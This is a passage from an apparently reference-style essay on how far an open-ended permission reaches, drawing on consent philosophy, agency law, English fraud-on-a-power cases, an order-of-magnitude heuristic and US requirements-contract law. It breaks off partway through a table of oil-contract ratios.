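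Manson solves this by asking why the act needs consent. The clinician needs permission to puncture the patient's skin, so the patient must know about the puncture and intend to allow it. She doesn't need to know that the syringe came from Scotland, because no rule forbids the use of Scottish objects. By the same reasoning, the grocer must know that the clerk will spend her money, but not which trees the apples grew on. The solution works less well for amounts. Spending $40 and spending $400 both need the grocer's permission because both use her money, so we can't work out from the rule against spending it how much she must have had in mind.

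### A game the speaker never thought about

An open-ended permission usually covers situations the grantor has not considered. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone asking him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person says, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought about dice, and ruled them out, when he gave the order.

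An intention surely doesn't have to be a conscious thought about the act. Few people who leave children with a sitter think through which games are unsuitable, but they can still truthfully say they didn't mean gambling. If conscious thought were required, the grocer's intention wouldn't settle whether 1,000 apples is too many, because she neither allowed nor excluded that number. Wittgenstein denies that meaning something requires thinking of it. A teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding 2 means him to write 1,002 after 1,000, even if the teacher never thought of that step.

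Anyone who has mastered the arithmetic will agree on the correct next number, but the word "game" has no sharp boundary. Wittgenstein writes that if someone drew one, he couldn't accept it as the line he had always had in mind, "For I did not want to draw one at all." Similarly, the grocer can truthfully say that she didn't mean 1,000 apples, much as the speaker didn't mean dice. But if someone later tells her that the limit was 340, she has no reason to recognize this as the number she intended.

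Some real permissions are deliberately broad. Biobanks store blood and genetic samples for research that nobody has yet designed, so donors can't know which projects they are allowing. Manson thinks a donor can still consent to research in general. That consent doesn't permit the biobank to sell her data or share it with insurance companies or the police. A donor may never have thought about insurers, but it would be odd to conclude that her consent reflected no view about them.

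The view can still hold when the grantor never thought about a particular act, if intentions include more than what people consciously consider. But it can no longer claim that her intention sets the limit "exactly", because such an intention can rule out extreme acts without fixing a precise limit. The view also needs an account of what she meant about the cases she didn't consider.

### What the grantor would have said

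When the teacher says that he already knew the pupil should write 1,002, Wittgenstein takes him to mean something like "if someone had asked me, I would have answered 1,002". One could similarly say that a permission covers an act if the grantor would have agreed to it when asked. The speaker would have refused the dice, and the host who pictured a golden retriever would have welcomed the labrador. The grocer would probably have refused 1,000 apples. This limit is close to what we have been calling the intended limit.

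But "if she had been asked" could refer to several different questions. If the clerk had asked, "What is the most I may buy?", the grocer might have said 300. If the clerk had asked, "Would 350 be all right?", she might have said yes, since it isn't many more than 300. If the clerk had gone on to ask about 360, and then 370, she might have agreed several more times before losing patience. None of these answers is obviously the one that shows what she really meant.

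When the grocer answers a question about 350 apples, she may be deciding for the first time rather than reporting an earlier decision. Wittgenstein describes someone who hears a piano tuner while in pain and says, "It'll soon stop." Asked whether he meant the pain or the piano-tuning, he says the piano-tuning. Wittgenstein suggests that he could be both observing a connection that already existed and making it with his answer. If the grocer sets a limit only when asked, it isn't clear that the limit applied to the instruction she gave before she heard the question.

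The time at which we consider what the grocer would have agreed to also matters. Suppose the clerk leaves at nine, and at ten a school orders 800 apples from the store. The grocer would have refused a purchase of 1,000 apples at nine but agreed to it at ten. If her answer at nine counts, the clerk exceeds her permission by buying the 1,000 apples the grocer now needs. If her answer at ten counts, the permission grew while the clerk was on the road, though the grocer told her nothing.

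It is also unclear how much the grocer should know when she answers. Manson considers the suggestion that a fact is irrelevant to consent if the person would have decided the same way had she known it. This fits the Scottish syringe, but he points out that people can regret consent they did give. In his example, a woman agrees to a casual encounter with a man who then pesters her for weeks because he expected a relationship. She would have refused had she known, but she did consent. Similarly, a grocer who knew her roof would leak that night and ruin the fruit would have refused even 40 apples, and nobody thinks the clerk needed that better-informed grocer's permission.

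Giving the grocer no extra information doesn't work either. If she doesn't know that the orchard has halved its prices, we learn little from her answer about what to do at the lower price. It seems sensible to compromise by asking what she would have said if she had known what the clerk knew at the orchard, but then the scope depends partly on the clerk's information and not only on the grocer's state of mind.

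Some of the answers a grantor would give if asked also shouldn't count. In 2013 Dougherty defended a theory on which sex is nonconsensual if a participant's will is opposed to any feature of it. Ichikawa explains that, on this theory, people seriously wrong a bigoted partner by keeping quiet about their own ancestry if the partner would have refused them because of it. Critics found this implausible and too demanding. A similar problem would arise if the grocer were secretly prejudiced against the orchard's owner. The grocer would have refused the purchase if asked, but the clerk hardly seems to have exceeded her permission.

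The test still settles some cases despite these difficulties. If the grocer would have refused 1,000 apples however the clerk put the question, and whichever reasonable set of facts she had, then buying 1,000 went beyond what she meant. If she would always have agreed to 220, that purchase was within what she meant. For some amounts in between, her answer would depend on how the clerk put the question or which facts she had, so her intention doesn't settle whether the clerk had permission to buy them.

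### Reading the grantor's mind

Even a definite intention doesn't help an agent who can't discover it. Bromwich notes that a friend who borrows her car can be confident that he may run errands in it and may not enter it in a demolition derby, but he can't know what she intends about the uses in between. If he guesses wrong, he violates her rights. Renzo argues that consent should protect the borrower as well as the owner. The borrower needs a fair chance to avoid wrongdoing. Without that chance, he could avoid it only by refusing to do anything that requires consent.

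Supporters of the mental account reply that this confuses what the permission is with how people find out about it. On their view, as Renzo describes it, the grantor first makes the change in her mind, and she communicates it to inform the agent. The agent can then have a separate duty to check. Ichikawa defends a similar separation without relying on private willingness. In his example, you ask to use his back yard, and he says yes just as a passing train drowns out his answer. Ichikawa thinks you have his consent but ought to make sure of it. If you use the yard without checking, you are reckless about his property rights but don't violate them.

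The separation works well in the back yard example because Ichikawa did say yes, and you could find this out by asking him again. But when a clerk telephones the grocer to ask about 350 apples, the grocer may have no answer until she hears the question. In that case she gives a new permission, and the clerk hasn't learned the scope of the old one.

Hidden restrictions are a harder test of this view. Manson changes the syringe case so that the patient has a phobia of Scottish objects. If she tells the clinician, the clinician may not use a Scottish syringe. If she could easily mention the phobia but doesn't, the mental account implies that the clinician wrongs her by using one, though perhaps blamelessly. Those who think consent requires an outward act hold that the clinician doesn't wrong her. Manson compares someone who promises to help clean a car today and silently adds "but only if there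 is a total eclipse". Most of us would think he had promised to help. Manson calls the comparison illustrative, not conclusive, since consent may not work like a promise.

In *Permissive consent* (2016), Manson argues that nobody can consent in the mind alone, because consent changes another person's reasons through an intention that the other person is meant to recognize, and a private thought can't do this. If he is right, the grocer's private number, however definite, can't limit the clerk's permission.

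### Permission as successful communication

An intermediate view requires both that the grantor intend to permit the act and that the agent understand this intention. On what Dougherty calls the Successful Communication Principle, an act is within the scope of consent when the recipient correctly interprets the grantor's behavior as intended to permit it. Millum and Bromwich (2018) defend an account of this kind in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. They argue that the two people must share an understanding of how consent will change the boundaries between them, and that they reach it through successful communication.

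Woodard traces the principle to an argument about control. If the clerk buys apples without realizing the grocer has permitted it, the grocer's decision hasn't controlled what the clerk does. On the mental account, the grocer can change what the clerk may do without influencing her.

Critics object that if consent requires the recipient's understanding, people can fail to give permission even when they have done everything they reasonably could. Under this requirement, if Bromwich leaves a note offering a friend her car, she hasn't consented until he reads it. Renzo worries about an email that ends up in a spam filter. In the summary of *Why We Should Reject the Uptake Condition*, Dougherty holds that a public commitment can be enough for consent even if the recipient hasn't understood it. Bromwich defends the requirement by appealing to the purpose of consent. If the note falls behind a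 shelf, her friend has no good reason to think he may take the car, so he can't use the note to justify taking it.

The philosopher Victor Tadros takes a position between these two. Dougherty, in *On Wrongs and Crimes*, describes it as the view that consent requires only an attempt to communicate. Tadros reasons that a duty rules out certain options when a person is deciding what to do, so lifting the duty involves trying to affect that person's reasoning. No one can sensibly try to do that while keeping the permission secret. Renzo replies with the parent at the security camera, who wants to avoid being the victim of a theft but has no hope of affecting the son's decision.

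Barrett's babysitter example shows where these accounts differ. Suppose a parent writes a note saying that the sitter may take the children to the amusement park, but the note slips behind the refrigerator and the sitter takes them there without having seen it. On the mental account, she had permission before the parent wrote the note. On Tadros's account, she had it because the parent tried to tell her, and on the Successful Communication Principle, she didn't have it. The parent would have little ground to complain about the trip itself, but could reasonably ask why the sitter went without any reason to think it was allowed.

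The principle solves only part of the problem of access. The clerk will know everything within her permission, because it excludes any act she hasn't understood to be permitted. But she can still wrongly think an act is permitted, because the grocer must also have intended to permit it. If the grocer meant up to 350 apples and the clerk understood up to 250, only 250 are within the scope. If she reasonably understood up to 1,000, the scope still stops at 350. The hidden ban on labradors and the unspoken phobia therefore still limit what is permitted.

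An open-ended permission creates a further difficulty because it is often meant to cover events that neither side foresaw. Someone who says "do what is needed" before leaving for a month may have said nothing specific about a burst pipe. If both people had to have the repair in mind, the agent wouldn't be allowed to call a plumber. The principle is plausible only if their shared understanding includes things they didn't discuss.

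In Manson's example, a shopkeeper who hears "Five red apples" doesn't ask whether the customer wants them rotten or thrown at him. Both rely on common knowledge about shops, so a customer who wants something unusual should say so. Likewise, the grocer should say so if she wants fewer apples than the clerk would suppose. For the same reason, the clerk shouldn't take her silence as permission for an extraordinary purchase. But if her failure to mention a restriction can widen what she has permitted, her intention is no longer a necessary condition of permission. Dougherty accepts this and holds that the evidence about how to interpret her consent determines its scope.

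## The view that evident purpose, reasonably read, sets the limit

A third view puts the limit where a reasonable agent would put it. The clerk infers what the grocer wanted the apples for from the instruction and whatever else she knows about the grocer and the store. The aim she would reasonably infer is the instruction's evident purpose. The grocer's private thoughts count only if the clerk has some sign of them, and the words of the instruction are one sign among others.

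The jurist Francis Lieber gave a well-known illustration of why agents have to read instructions this way. In an 1839 passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reprints, a housekeeper hands a servant money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat". Lieber counts eight things she hasn't said. The servant should go now, or as soon as he finishes his other work. The money is for the meat, not a present. He should buy the kind of meat the household usually puts in soup, get the best he can at a fair price, and go to the family's usual butcher or a convenient stall, not one across town. He should bring back the change, do nothing to spoil the meat on the way, and remember that it is for the family, not him.

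Lieber thinks the housekeeper would have been no safer if she had said all of this, because each of the eight specifications would have needed further specifications, such as what counts as a fair price or how far away is too far. At some point she has to trust the servant's common sense and good faith. This weakens the argument that a grantor who wants a limit should state it, at least when the limit isn't a number.

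### The standard in agency law

American agency law has a test of this kind. Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority if, when she acts, she reasonably believes that the principal wants her to act that way, and that belief accords with what the principal has conveyed to her. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* prints in full, explains how to work out what she may reasonably believe.

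The clerk starts with the grocer's "manifestations" to her, meaning whatever the grocer said or did that showed the clerk what the grocer wanted. Conduct can be enough, so the park tickets on Barrett's kitchen counter would count. A maximum that the grocer mentioned only to her husband would not count.

The clerk's authority covers the acts that these manifestations designate or imply, and also acts "necessary or incidental" to the grocer's objectives. In Open Casebook's example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy gasoline at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system. An auctioneer may accept bids without specific permission, because that is how auctioneers sell things. In a harder exercise from the casebook, the head of a family has authority to settle a lawsuit with a man who leases the family's land for its timber. Presumably she may not settle it by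 giving him the land, since a reasonable person wouldn't infer from her authority to settle with a tenant that her relatives were willing to give up the land.

An agent who knows what the principal means by an instruction must go by that meaning, even if an outsider would read the words differently. She may rely on what a reasonable person in her position would understand only if she doesn't know what the principal means. In the earlier example, the grocer orders ten crates of apples, thinking that a crate holds 20, when the orchard packs 100. A new clerk who has no idea how many apples the store sells can reasonably take the order at face value, so she has authority to buy all 1,000. An experienced clerk who is aware of the mistake knows that the grocer wants 200 apples, and should buy two crates. The rule gives the experienced clerk less freedom, but only she knows enough to prevent the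 waste.

The agent must actually hold the belief that gives her authority. In another of the casebook's exercises, Anne manages a photographer's business. She may endorse and deposit checks, but from what the photographer has told her, she believes she may not make other commitments. A magazine sends a check with a notice on the back that whoever endorses it releases all claims against the magazine. Signing checks is part of Anne's job, but she doesn't believe the photographer wants her to give up any claims, so under section 2.01 she seems to have no authority to release them.

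Under both sections, an agent's authority is determined at the time she decides and acts. The school's late order for 800 apples therefore counts only if the clerk hears about it before she buys. Authority can also shrink without any change in the wording of the permission. Under section 3.09, it ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. So the clerk with a written order for up to 1,000 apples probably loses her authority to buy that many when she sees the refrigeration fail.

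### What loyalty adds

Under section 2.02, an agent must also read her instructions in light of her duty of loyalty. DeMott (2015), in *Defining agency and its scope*, explains why loyalty matters here by describing an agent as an extension of the principal. An agent's job is to interpret instructions faithfully, as she reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time she decides what to do. Trustees and some others who hold powers on someone's behalf are instead substitutes, whose job is to act in that person's best interests.

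An agent can fail at this by being too literal. Suppose the clerk gets on well with the orchard's owner and buys 1,000 apples because the grocer "never gave a number". Perhaps the words allow it, but a loyal agent doesn't choose a reading just because she can get away with it. *Ireland v Livingston*, the case of the short sugar cargo, is consistent with this. The agents in Mauritius honestly didn't know which of two things Livingston meant. If they had known he wanted a single full cargo, they couldn't have relied on the other reading.

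An agent can also be too independent. The clerk may think the store should give up fruit and sell flowers, and she may be right. She can suggest it to the grocer, but she can't come back from the orchard with tulips. DeMott connects this to the principal's control. Because a principal can send new instructions at any time, the agent has to serve the principal's current wishes rather than her own idea of the principal's good.

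DeMott illustrates the point with *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a 2013 US Supreme Court case. California's elected officials had declined to defend a ballot measure against same-sex marriage, and the measure's sponsors claimed they could defend it as the state's agents. The Court disagreed, partly because the sponsors answered to nobody. They could also run the case without considering the state's limited resources, changes in public opinion or the effect on its other priorities. A real agent of the state would have had to consider all of these, even if its only instruction was to defend the measure.

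A devoted clerk can still be badly wrong about how many apples the grocer wants. The Restatement therefore requires her belief about the grocer's wishes to be reasonable as well as faithful.

### The evidential account of consent

Dougherty reaches a similar position in moral philosophy. On what Dougherty calls the Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa quotes in full, an act is within the scope of a person's consent if it meets three conditions:

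- The person has given consent and hasn't withdrawn it.
- The available evidence gives enough support to the interpretation that she intends her consent to apply to this act.
- The evidence that the recipient would have after making the inquiries he ought to make supports that interpretation too.

As Woodard explains, evidence about how to interpret consent counts only if the giver and the recipient must both reasonably accept that it is relevant. It can include conventions, past exchanges and what the recipient knows about the giver, and no source automatically outranks the others. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be.

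The clerk's evidence includes the usual stock of 200 apples, her earlier trips to the orchard and the amount of cash the grocer gave her. This evidence strongly supports buying 220 apples and hardly supports buying 1,000. Buying 350 might look acceptable on this evidence, but if the clerk ought to have telephoned first, what she would have learned from the call also matters.

Dougherty defends the principle by arguing that consent matters because the person who receives it can cite it to the person who gave it, as a justification for what he did. If the grocer complains about the 220 apples, the clerk can answer that the grocer sent her for apples and the orchard sold them by the crate. That answer would hold even if the grocer had a secret limit of 210, but she would have no comparable answer for 1,000 apples.

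The account differs from agency law when the recipient is unaware of the evidence. Woodard notes that such evidence can still be "available" in Dougherty's sense. So if Barrett's babysitter takes the children to the park without noticing the tickets on the counter, the trip may be within the scope of the parent's consent. Under section 2.01 she would have no actual authority unless she believed, on some other reasonable ground, that the parent wanted the trip. The law seems right about this. Woodard doubts that anyone can justify an act by citing consent she didn't know about, and a sitter who found the tickets only after she got home would have trouble citing them as her reason for going.

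Ichikawa's main criticism is that Dougherty turns a duty to make sure of consent into part of consent itself. He discusses a patient who agrees to a procedure in faltering English, leaving the doctor unsure whether the patient means to agree to a biopsy. We would naturally say that the doctor should find out whether the patient has consented. But on the Due Diligence Principle, the patient hasn't consented because the evidence is too weak, so there is nothing to find out. If the doctor then learns more about how the patient speaks and which medical terms the patient knows, and concludes that the patient did mean to agree, the principle implies that the patient's consent now covers the biopsy, although the patient has said and done nothing more. Ichikawa calls this "quite a strange result". He would say that the patient consented all along, and that a doctor who went ahead without checking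 would be careless but wouldn't have committed an assault.

He also thinks the principle is too demanding. Suppose a surgeon with a foreign degree and a local license works in a town where many people are xenophobic. Until she investigates, it is an open question whether a given patient would accept her. According to Ichikawa, the principle implies that if she operates without asking, she acts outside the patient's consent, even if that patient has no prejudice.

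Dougherty could answer that the town's xenophobia doesn't count as evidence. Evidence counts only if both people must reasonably accept its relevance, and a surgeon needn't accept that her patients' possible bigotry bears on what they have agreed to. This reply depends heavily on the word "reasonably", and Woodard points out that Dougherty doesn't define it.

The biopsy case is harder to answer directly, but it may have little bearing on open-ended permissions. The patient had a definite intention for the doctor to discover, whereas the grocer may never have thought about 350 apples. This difference is also a problem for Dougherty's principle as written, which requires evidence that the grocer *intends* her consent to apply to the purchase. If she had no intention about 350 apples, strong evidence of one would be misleading. The Restatement's question, what the clerk may reasonably believe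 the grocer wishes, fits her situation better.

Another option is to treat the duty to check as separate from the scope of the permission. The scope then depends on what the agent could reasonably understand from the evidence, and an agent who doesn't check may commit a separate wrong. Dougherty once treated the duty as separate. The abstract of Dougherty's earlier article *Affirmative Consent and Due Diligence* describes a duty to investigate whether a sexual partner is willing, and presents it as acceptable both to people who think consent is a state of mind and to people who think it is behavior. The separation can't be complete, because a belief that the clerk could have tested with one telephone call may not be reasonable.

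The accounts disagree about Ichikawa's back yard example, in which a train drowns out his yes. Dougherty would have to say that you have no permission to use the yard. Ichikawa's answer, that you do, seems better, since he could hardly disown what he had just agreed to. But his account loses this advantage when a grantor never mentioned a number, because then the agent hasn't missed anything the grantor said.

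Woodard worries, more practically, that there is too much evidence about a person's conventions, history and personality to weigh, and that people in a dispute will disagree about what is reasonable. In ordinary cases the weighing is quick, as when Lieber's servant interprets his order without noticing that he does so. But Woodard is right about contested cases, where each side has real evidence and neither is obviously unreasonable.

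### Acts within the words but for the wrong purpose

English law also uses purpose to judge acts that the words of a power clearly allow. Lawyers call the rule "fraud on a power", but Lord Parker explained in *Vatcher v Paull* (1915) that it need not involve dishonesty. It is enough that someone exercised the power "for a purpose, or with an intention, beyond the scope" of the document that created it.

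*Fraud on a Power*, a lecture by UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2019), describes an 1864 case. A family settlement gave someone the power to award a fund to either or both of two daughters. The holder of the power awarded all of it to one daughter, which the words allowed, but she had agreed to keep only half. The other half would be invested in the names of the daughter, her brother and the holder, who could later distribute it as they liked. The court set the award aside.

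The leading modern example is the UK Supreme Court's *Eclairs Group Ltd v JKX Oil & Gas plc* (2015). In 2013 the directors of JKX, an English oil and gas company, believed that two shareholders who together held 39% of its shares were trying to take control of it cheaply. The company asked the two whether they had any agreement with each other, and they denied it. Article 42 of the company's constitution let the board suspend a shareholder's votes if it had reasonable cause to believe that such an answer was false. The directors suspended the two shareholders' votes six days before the annual meeting, where those votes could have blocked several of the board's proposals.

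The trial judge, Mann, found that the directors had reasonable cause to think the answers were false, so the condition in article 42 was met. He also accepted that they honestly wanted to benefit the company. But four of the six directors whose motives he examined had used the power to get the proposals through, so he set the suspensions aside. The Court of Appeal reversed him by a majority, partly because article 42 stated no purpose that could limit the board.

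The UK Supreme Court restored Mann's result. Lord Sumption rejected the company's argument that a power with no stated purpose has no limit except what is strictly necessary to make it work. Judges can infer the purpose from the power's terms, their effect and the business context. He found that article 42 was meant to press shareholders into answering, to protect the company from making decisions without the information, and to punish those who didn't answer. It was not meant to help the board win a vote. So someone who grants an open-ended permission without saying what it is for hasn't agreed to every use of it.

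According to Lord Sumption, the rule concerns the abuse of a power and not its excess. An agent exceeds a power by doing something it doesn't cover, and abuses it by acting within it for a bad reason. We therefore have to look at the agent's actual motives. Suppose a parent leaves park tickets on the counter for two babysitters. One takes the children because they love rollercoasters, and the other takes them because her boyfriend works there. Both trips are within the words and context of the permission, but the second sitter may have abused it.

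Mixed motives make this harder. Lord Sumption thought that an improper purpose should invalidate a decision only if the directors wouldn't have made the decision without it. On that test, if the second sitter would have taken the children anyway for their own enjoyment, her trip would still be permitted. Lord Hodge agreed with the test, but the other three justices left the question open. Mann thought it "virtually inevitable" that the JKX directors would have suspended the votes for proper reasons alone, but they hadn't argued this at trial, and he wouldn't let them raise it so late.

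Sales doubts that excess and abuse are separate. Judges who work out the purpose of a power from its terms and context seem to be interpreting it, and we could just as well say that the power never covered acts done for other reasons. For most purposes the choice matters little to the grantor, who can object either way, but it matters to the agent because, if motives are part of the scope, nobody can tell from the act and the circumstances alone whether the act was permitted.

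### Why purpose seldom fixes an amount

Lieber's list of what the housekeeper left unsaid covers the time, the shop, the quality and the price, but not the amount of meat. The word "soup" rules out a birthday cake and suggests that the servant should not buy a whole cow, but it doesn't help him choose between two pounds and four.

The amusement park raises the same problem. The parent wanted the children to have fun, and two days of rollercoasters are fun. If the purpose were the only limit, the sitter could have kept them there for a week, because each extra day would have served it. Barrett's objection to the trip must therefore rest on something other than the parent's purpose.

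Purpose limits the amount when the agent can finish the job. Once the brakes work, the repairer has no reason to keep going, and the length of the drive determines roughly how much gasoline the driver needs. An aim such as fun has no such end point. Stocking a store is somewhere in between. Apples that rot before anyone buys them don't help the store, so the purpose rules out buying so many that some must rot. But if the store sells 200 apples a week and they keep for two months in a cold room, it could sell a purchase of 1,000 in five weeks. The grocer might still be furious about the purchase, and the purpose of the apples alone wouldn't explain why.

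The grocer probably has other uses for the money. Suppose apples cost 50 cents each, the store has $600 in the bank, and the grocer needs $300 of it for wages on Friday. The clerk can buy up to 600 apples without touching the wages. If she buys 1,000, only $100 will be left. The wages set a numerical limit that the aim of stocking the shelves did not. A loyal agent has to consider such needs for the same reason that an agent of California would have had to consider the state's other priorities. The parent has other aims too, and a sitter doesn't need to be told that one of them is knowing where the children are sleeping. But she may know nothing about the parent's mortgage, and she can consider only the needs she knows about or should expect.

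When many people do the same kind of task, custom can indicate how much an agent may do. If small grocers usually buy three weeks' stock at harvest time, a clerk who buys 600 apples in October is acting normally. But custom is a poor guide when the grantor is unusual, so a clerk who knows that her employer hates holding stock should follow that preference instead.

Past dealings are better evidence of what a particular grantor accepts. If the clerk bought 400 apples last autumn and the grocer paid for them cheerfully, the clerk has good reason to think that 400 is acceptable again. But silence is weaker evidence than approval. Suppose the clerk buys 20% more on each trip, going from 200 apples to almost 500 after five increases, and the grocer never objects. The grocer may not have noticed the increases, so it would be odd to conclude that she had agreed to more than double her usual order.

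Whether the grantor can undo the act also matters. If the orchard takes back unsold apples, the grocer can decide whether to keep them when the truck arrives. She keeps the control that DeMott treats as essential to agency, and a mistake does her little harm, so on Dougherty's account the clerk needs less evidence that the purchase is welcome. She has no such choice if the sale is final. Similarly, the babysitter can turn the car around if the parent calls an hour into the drive, but by the next morning the children have already spent the night away. Reversibility alone can't bring an act within a permission, so the clerk couldn't order a grand piano for the store just because the seller accepts returns.

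These considerations can conflict. An orchard that is closing down may offer apples at half price with no returns, which makes a large purchase cheaper but impossible to undo. An order of 600 apples may be customary even though the clerk has never bought more than 250. Nobody has a formula for weighing these considerations, and two reasonable clerks could buy 300 apples and 450. Both would be surprised if a third bought 2,000, which is why some people prefer a cruder test that compares an act with its usual size.

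## The order-of-magnitude heuristic

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The grocer usually keeps 200 apples on hand, so a clerk who comes back with 2,000 has bought an order of magnitude more than the grocer would expect. The order-of-magnitude heuristic is a rule of thumb for cases like this. The clerk can apply it before she buys anything, and the grocer or a judge can apply it afterward:

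1. Estimate the baseline for this kind of task.
2. Divide the size of the act by the baseline.
3. If the result is about ten or more, presume that the act is outside the scope of the permission, unless there is specific evidence that the grantor would accept it.

The evidence in the third step has to be about the size of the act. If the grocer mentioned on Monday that she was supplying a county fair, the clerk has a specific reason to think the clerk is allowed to buy 2,000 apples. The clerk's sense that the grocer trusts her isn't enough, because a grocer can trust a clerk completely and still want only 200 apples.

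A ratio below ten doesn't show that the agent had permission. Barrett thought her clerk went too far at only five times the usual stock.

The heuristic is informal. Neither the Restatement's test of actual authority nor Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle contains a number. Ten is a convenient round figure, but there is some reason to choose it, since a threshold of two would catch ordinary differences of judgment between sensible clerks and a threshold of a hundred would miss a clerk who bought 19,000.

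### What the grantor's silence suggests

The heuristic relies on the same inference from silence that Barrett made about the grocer. People tend to mention what is unusual about a request because they know they will otherwise get the usual thing. If the grocer mentions nothing unusual, the clerk can infer that the request is probably an ordinary one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance the grocer wants at least 2,000 apples. If she does, there is a 90% chance she will mention the quantity. If she wants an ordinary amount, there is only a 20% chance she will. She then says "buy apples for the store" and leaves without mentioning a quantity, so the chance that she wants at least 2,000 falls from 5% to less than 1%.

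This reasoning depends on the grocer being more likely to mention a large quantity than a normal one. If she told the clerk about the county fair yesterday, she may see no need to bring it up again. A grocer running for a train may leave out the quantity, whatever it is.

The grocer's silence is also better evidence of what she wants than of what she would accept. Suppose someone with a garden full of ripe tomatoes tells a neighbor to take some. She expects him to take four, and he takes forty. She may be delighted, because the extra tomatoes would have rotted. So the clerk can't conclude that the grocer would reject an amount just because she didn't have it in mind. The extra must also leave her worse off, as it nearly always does when it is money.

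### Great excesses and clear ones

The heuristic also lets people condemn an act without first agreeing on the limit. Someone who thinks the grocer's limit was 300 apples may never persuade someone who thinks it was 600, but both can agree that 2,000 was too many.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished clear mistakes from great ones, and his distinction helps to explain when this works. He was addressing a different question, whether people must follow an authority's directive if it is mistaken. On his account, directives are useful because people can act on them without reconsidering the reasons for and against. If people could ignore any directive that contained a great mistake, they would have to reconsider those reasons every time to check for one. They can recognize a clear mistake without doing this. Raz left open whether a clear mistake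 cancels a directive's authority, but he insisted that a mistake can be either clear or great without being both.

His example is a long addition. If someone adds thirty numbers, exactly one of which has a decimal fraction, and gets a whole number, anyone can see that the answer is wrong, even if it is off by less than one. Another answer might be off by thousands, and nobody would find out without doing the sum again.

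With permissions, too, the size of an excess doesn't determine how easy it is to see. If the grocer says "no more than 300" and the clerk buys 301, the excess is tiny but clear. Now suppose an assistant has permission to renew a firm's software subscriptions. He signs a renewal at the same monthly price as last year, but the new contract charges that price for each employee. The firm now owes far more than ten times what it paid before, and he would have to work through the pricing terms to discover this.

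So even a large excess is clear to the agent only if she knows the baseline and can see how large her own act is. A clerk on her first day may not know how many apples the store sells, so 2,000 might seem no stranger to her than 200. The assistant knows last year's bill but has misjudged this year's. The heuristic won't help either of them notice the excess, although it may be obvious to the grantor as soon as the truck or the invoice arrives.

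### How much an agent can learn from a ratio

Even an agent who knows the ratio may be unsure how much it matters. A simple model, devised for this reference, shows what the ratio's importance depends on. The model's numbers are assumptions, not measurements of real grantors.

Let *m* be the agent's best guess of the intended limit. The agent may be wrong in either direction, and it is natural to measure the error in multiples, so that guessing half the true limit is as large an error as guessing double. We can do this by using logarithms to base 10, on which every factor of ten counts as one unit. Suppose that the logarithm of the true limit follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centered on the logarithm of *m* with standard deviation σ. The chance that the limit is at least *k* times the agent's guess is then

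1 − Φ(log₁₀ *k* / σ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

With σ = 0.5, there is about a two-thirds chance that the limit lies between a third of the agent's guess and three times it. An agent who has worked for the grantor for a few months might be this uncertain. With σ = 1, the two-thirds range runs from a tenth of the guess to ten times it, which might fit a stranger. With σ = 0.2, it runs from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the guess, which might fit an agent who knows the grantor well.

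| How well the agent knows the grantor | Chance that the limit is at least 2*m* | At least 5*m* | At least 10*m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well (σ = 0.2) | 7% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Moderately (σ = 0.5) | 27% | 8% | 2% |
| Hardly at all (σ = 1) | 38% | 24% | 16% |

An act ten times larger than the agent's best guess of the limit is almost certainly too large if she knows the grantor moderately well, but if she is a stranger, it still has about a one in six chance of being within the limit. That chance falls to 2% at a hundred times her guess for a stranger, and at two and a half times for someone who knows the grantor well.

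In the model, any act above *m* is more likely than not to exceed the limit, however little the agent knows. A stranger has a higher chance of being within the limit because she knows less about where it lies. Her ignorance is a reason to find out more before acting, and it does not justify taking more liberties. The agent should start to worry long before she is nearly certain that she has gone too far.

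The model compares a purchase with the grocer's intended limit, whereas the heuristic compares it with the baseline. Suppose the clerk's best guess of the limit is 400 apples, twice the baseline. A purchase of 2,000 is ten times the baseline but only five times this guess, so with σ = 0.5 the chance that the grocer would accept it is 8%, not the 2% it would be if the guess equaled the baseline. A purchase of 1,000 is two and a half times the guess, and the chance is 21% for a clerk with σ = 0.5 and 2% for one with σ = 0.2. Barrett's verdict on the 1,000 apples is therefore reasonable if the clerk knows the store well, although the purchase is only half the size that triggers the heuristic.

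The model is crude in other ways. With a guess of 400 and σ = 0.5, it implies a 27% chance that the grocer wouldn't accept even her usual 200 apples, which is hard to believe. If we rule that out, the chance that she would accept 2,000 rises from 8% to 11%. Real grantors may also have extreme limits more often than a bell curve predicts. Finally, the clerk's guess should already reflect the grocer's silence about quantity, so citing that silence as a further reason against a large purchase counts it twice.

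### Disproportionate quantities in sales law

American sales law has a test that starts with the same steps, a baseline and a comparison. In a requirements contract, a seller agrees to supply as much of something as the buyer turns out to need, often at a price they fixed beforehand. The buyer therefore decides how much the seller must deliver. The Vermont Legislature's *Output, requirements, and exclusive dealings* is that state's version of section 2-306 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings. The buyer's requirements must arise in good faith, and the buyer may not demand a quantity "unreasonably disproportionate to any stated estimate". If the contract contains no estimate, the demand is compared with normal or comparable earlier requirements. The section sets no number at which a demand becomes excessive.

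The official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version, help distinguish the baseline from the limit. A maximum in the contract clearly limits how far the quantity may vary, while an estimate is the center around which the parties intend it to vary. The comments also allow normal expansion of the buyer's business, but not a sudden expansion of the plant whose needs the contract covers.

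In *Orange & Rockland Utilities, Inc. v. Amerada Hess Corp*, the New York judge Margett (1977) had to apply the section and found no earlier decision on what "unreasonably disproportionate" meant. In December 1969 Orange and Rockland, a utility, agreed to buy the oil it needed for a power plant from Hess at a fixed $2.14 a barrel. The contract included an estimate of the oil needed each year. By the end of October 1970 the market price had passed $4, and the utility was using far more oil than it had predicted. Hess supplied the 1970 estimate plus 10%, and roughly the estimated amounts in later years. The utility bought the rest elsewhere and sued for the extra cost.

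The figures in Margett's opinion give these ratios:

| Period | Estimate (barrels) | Actual use (barrels) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1,750,000 | 2,294,845 | 1.3 |
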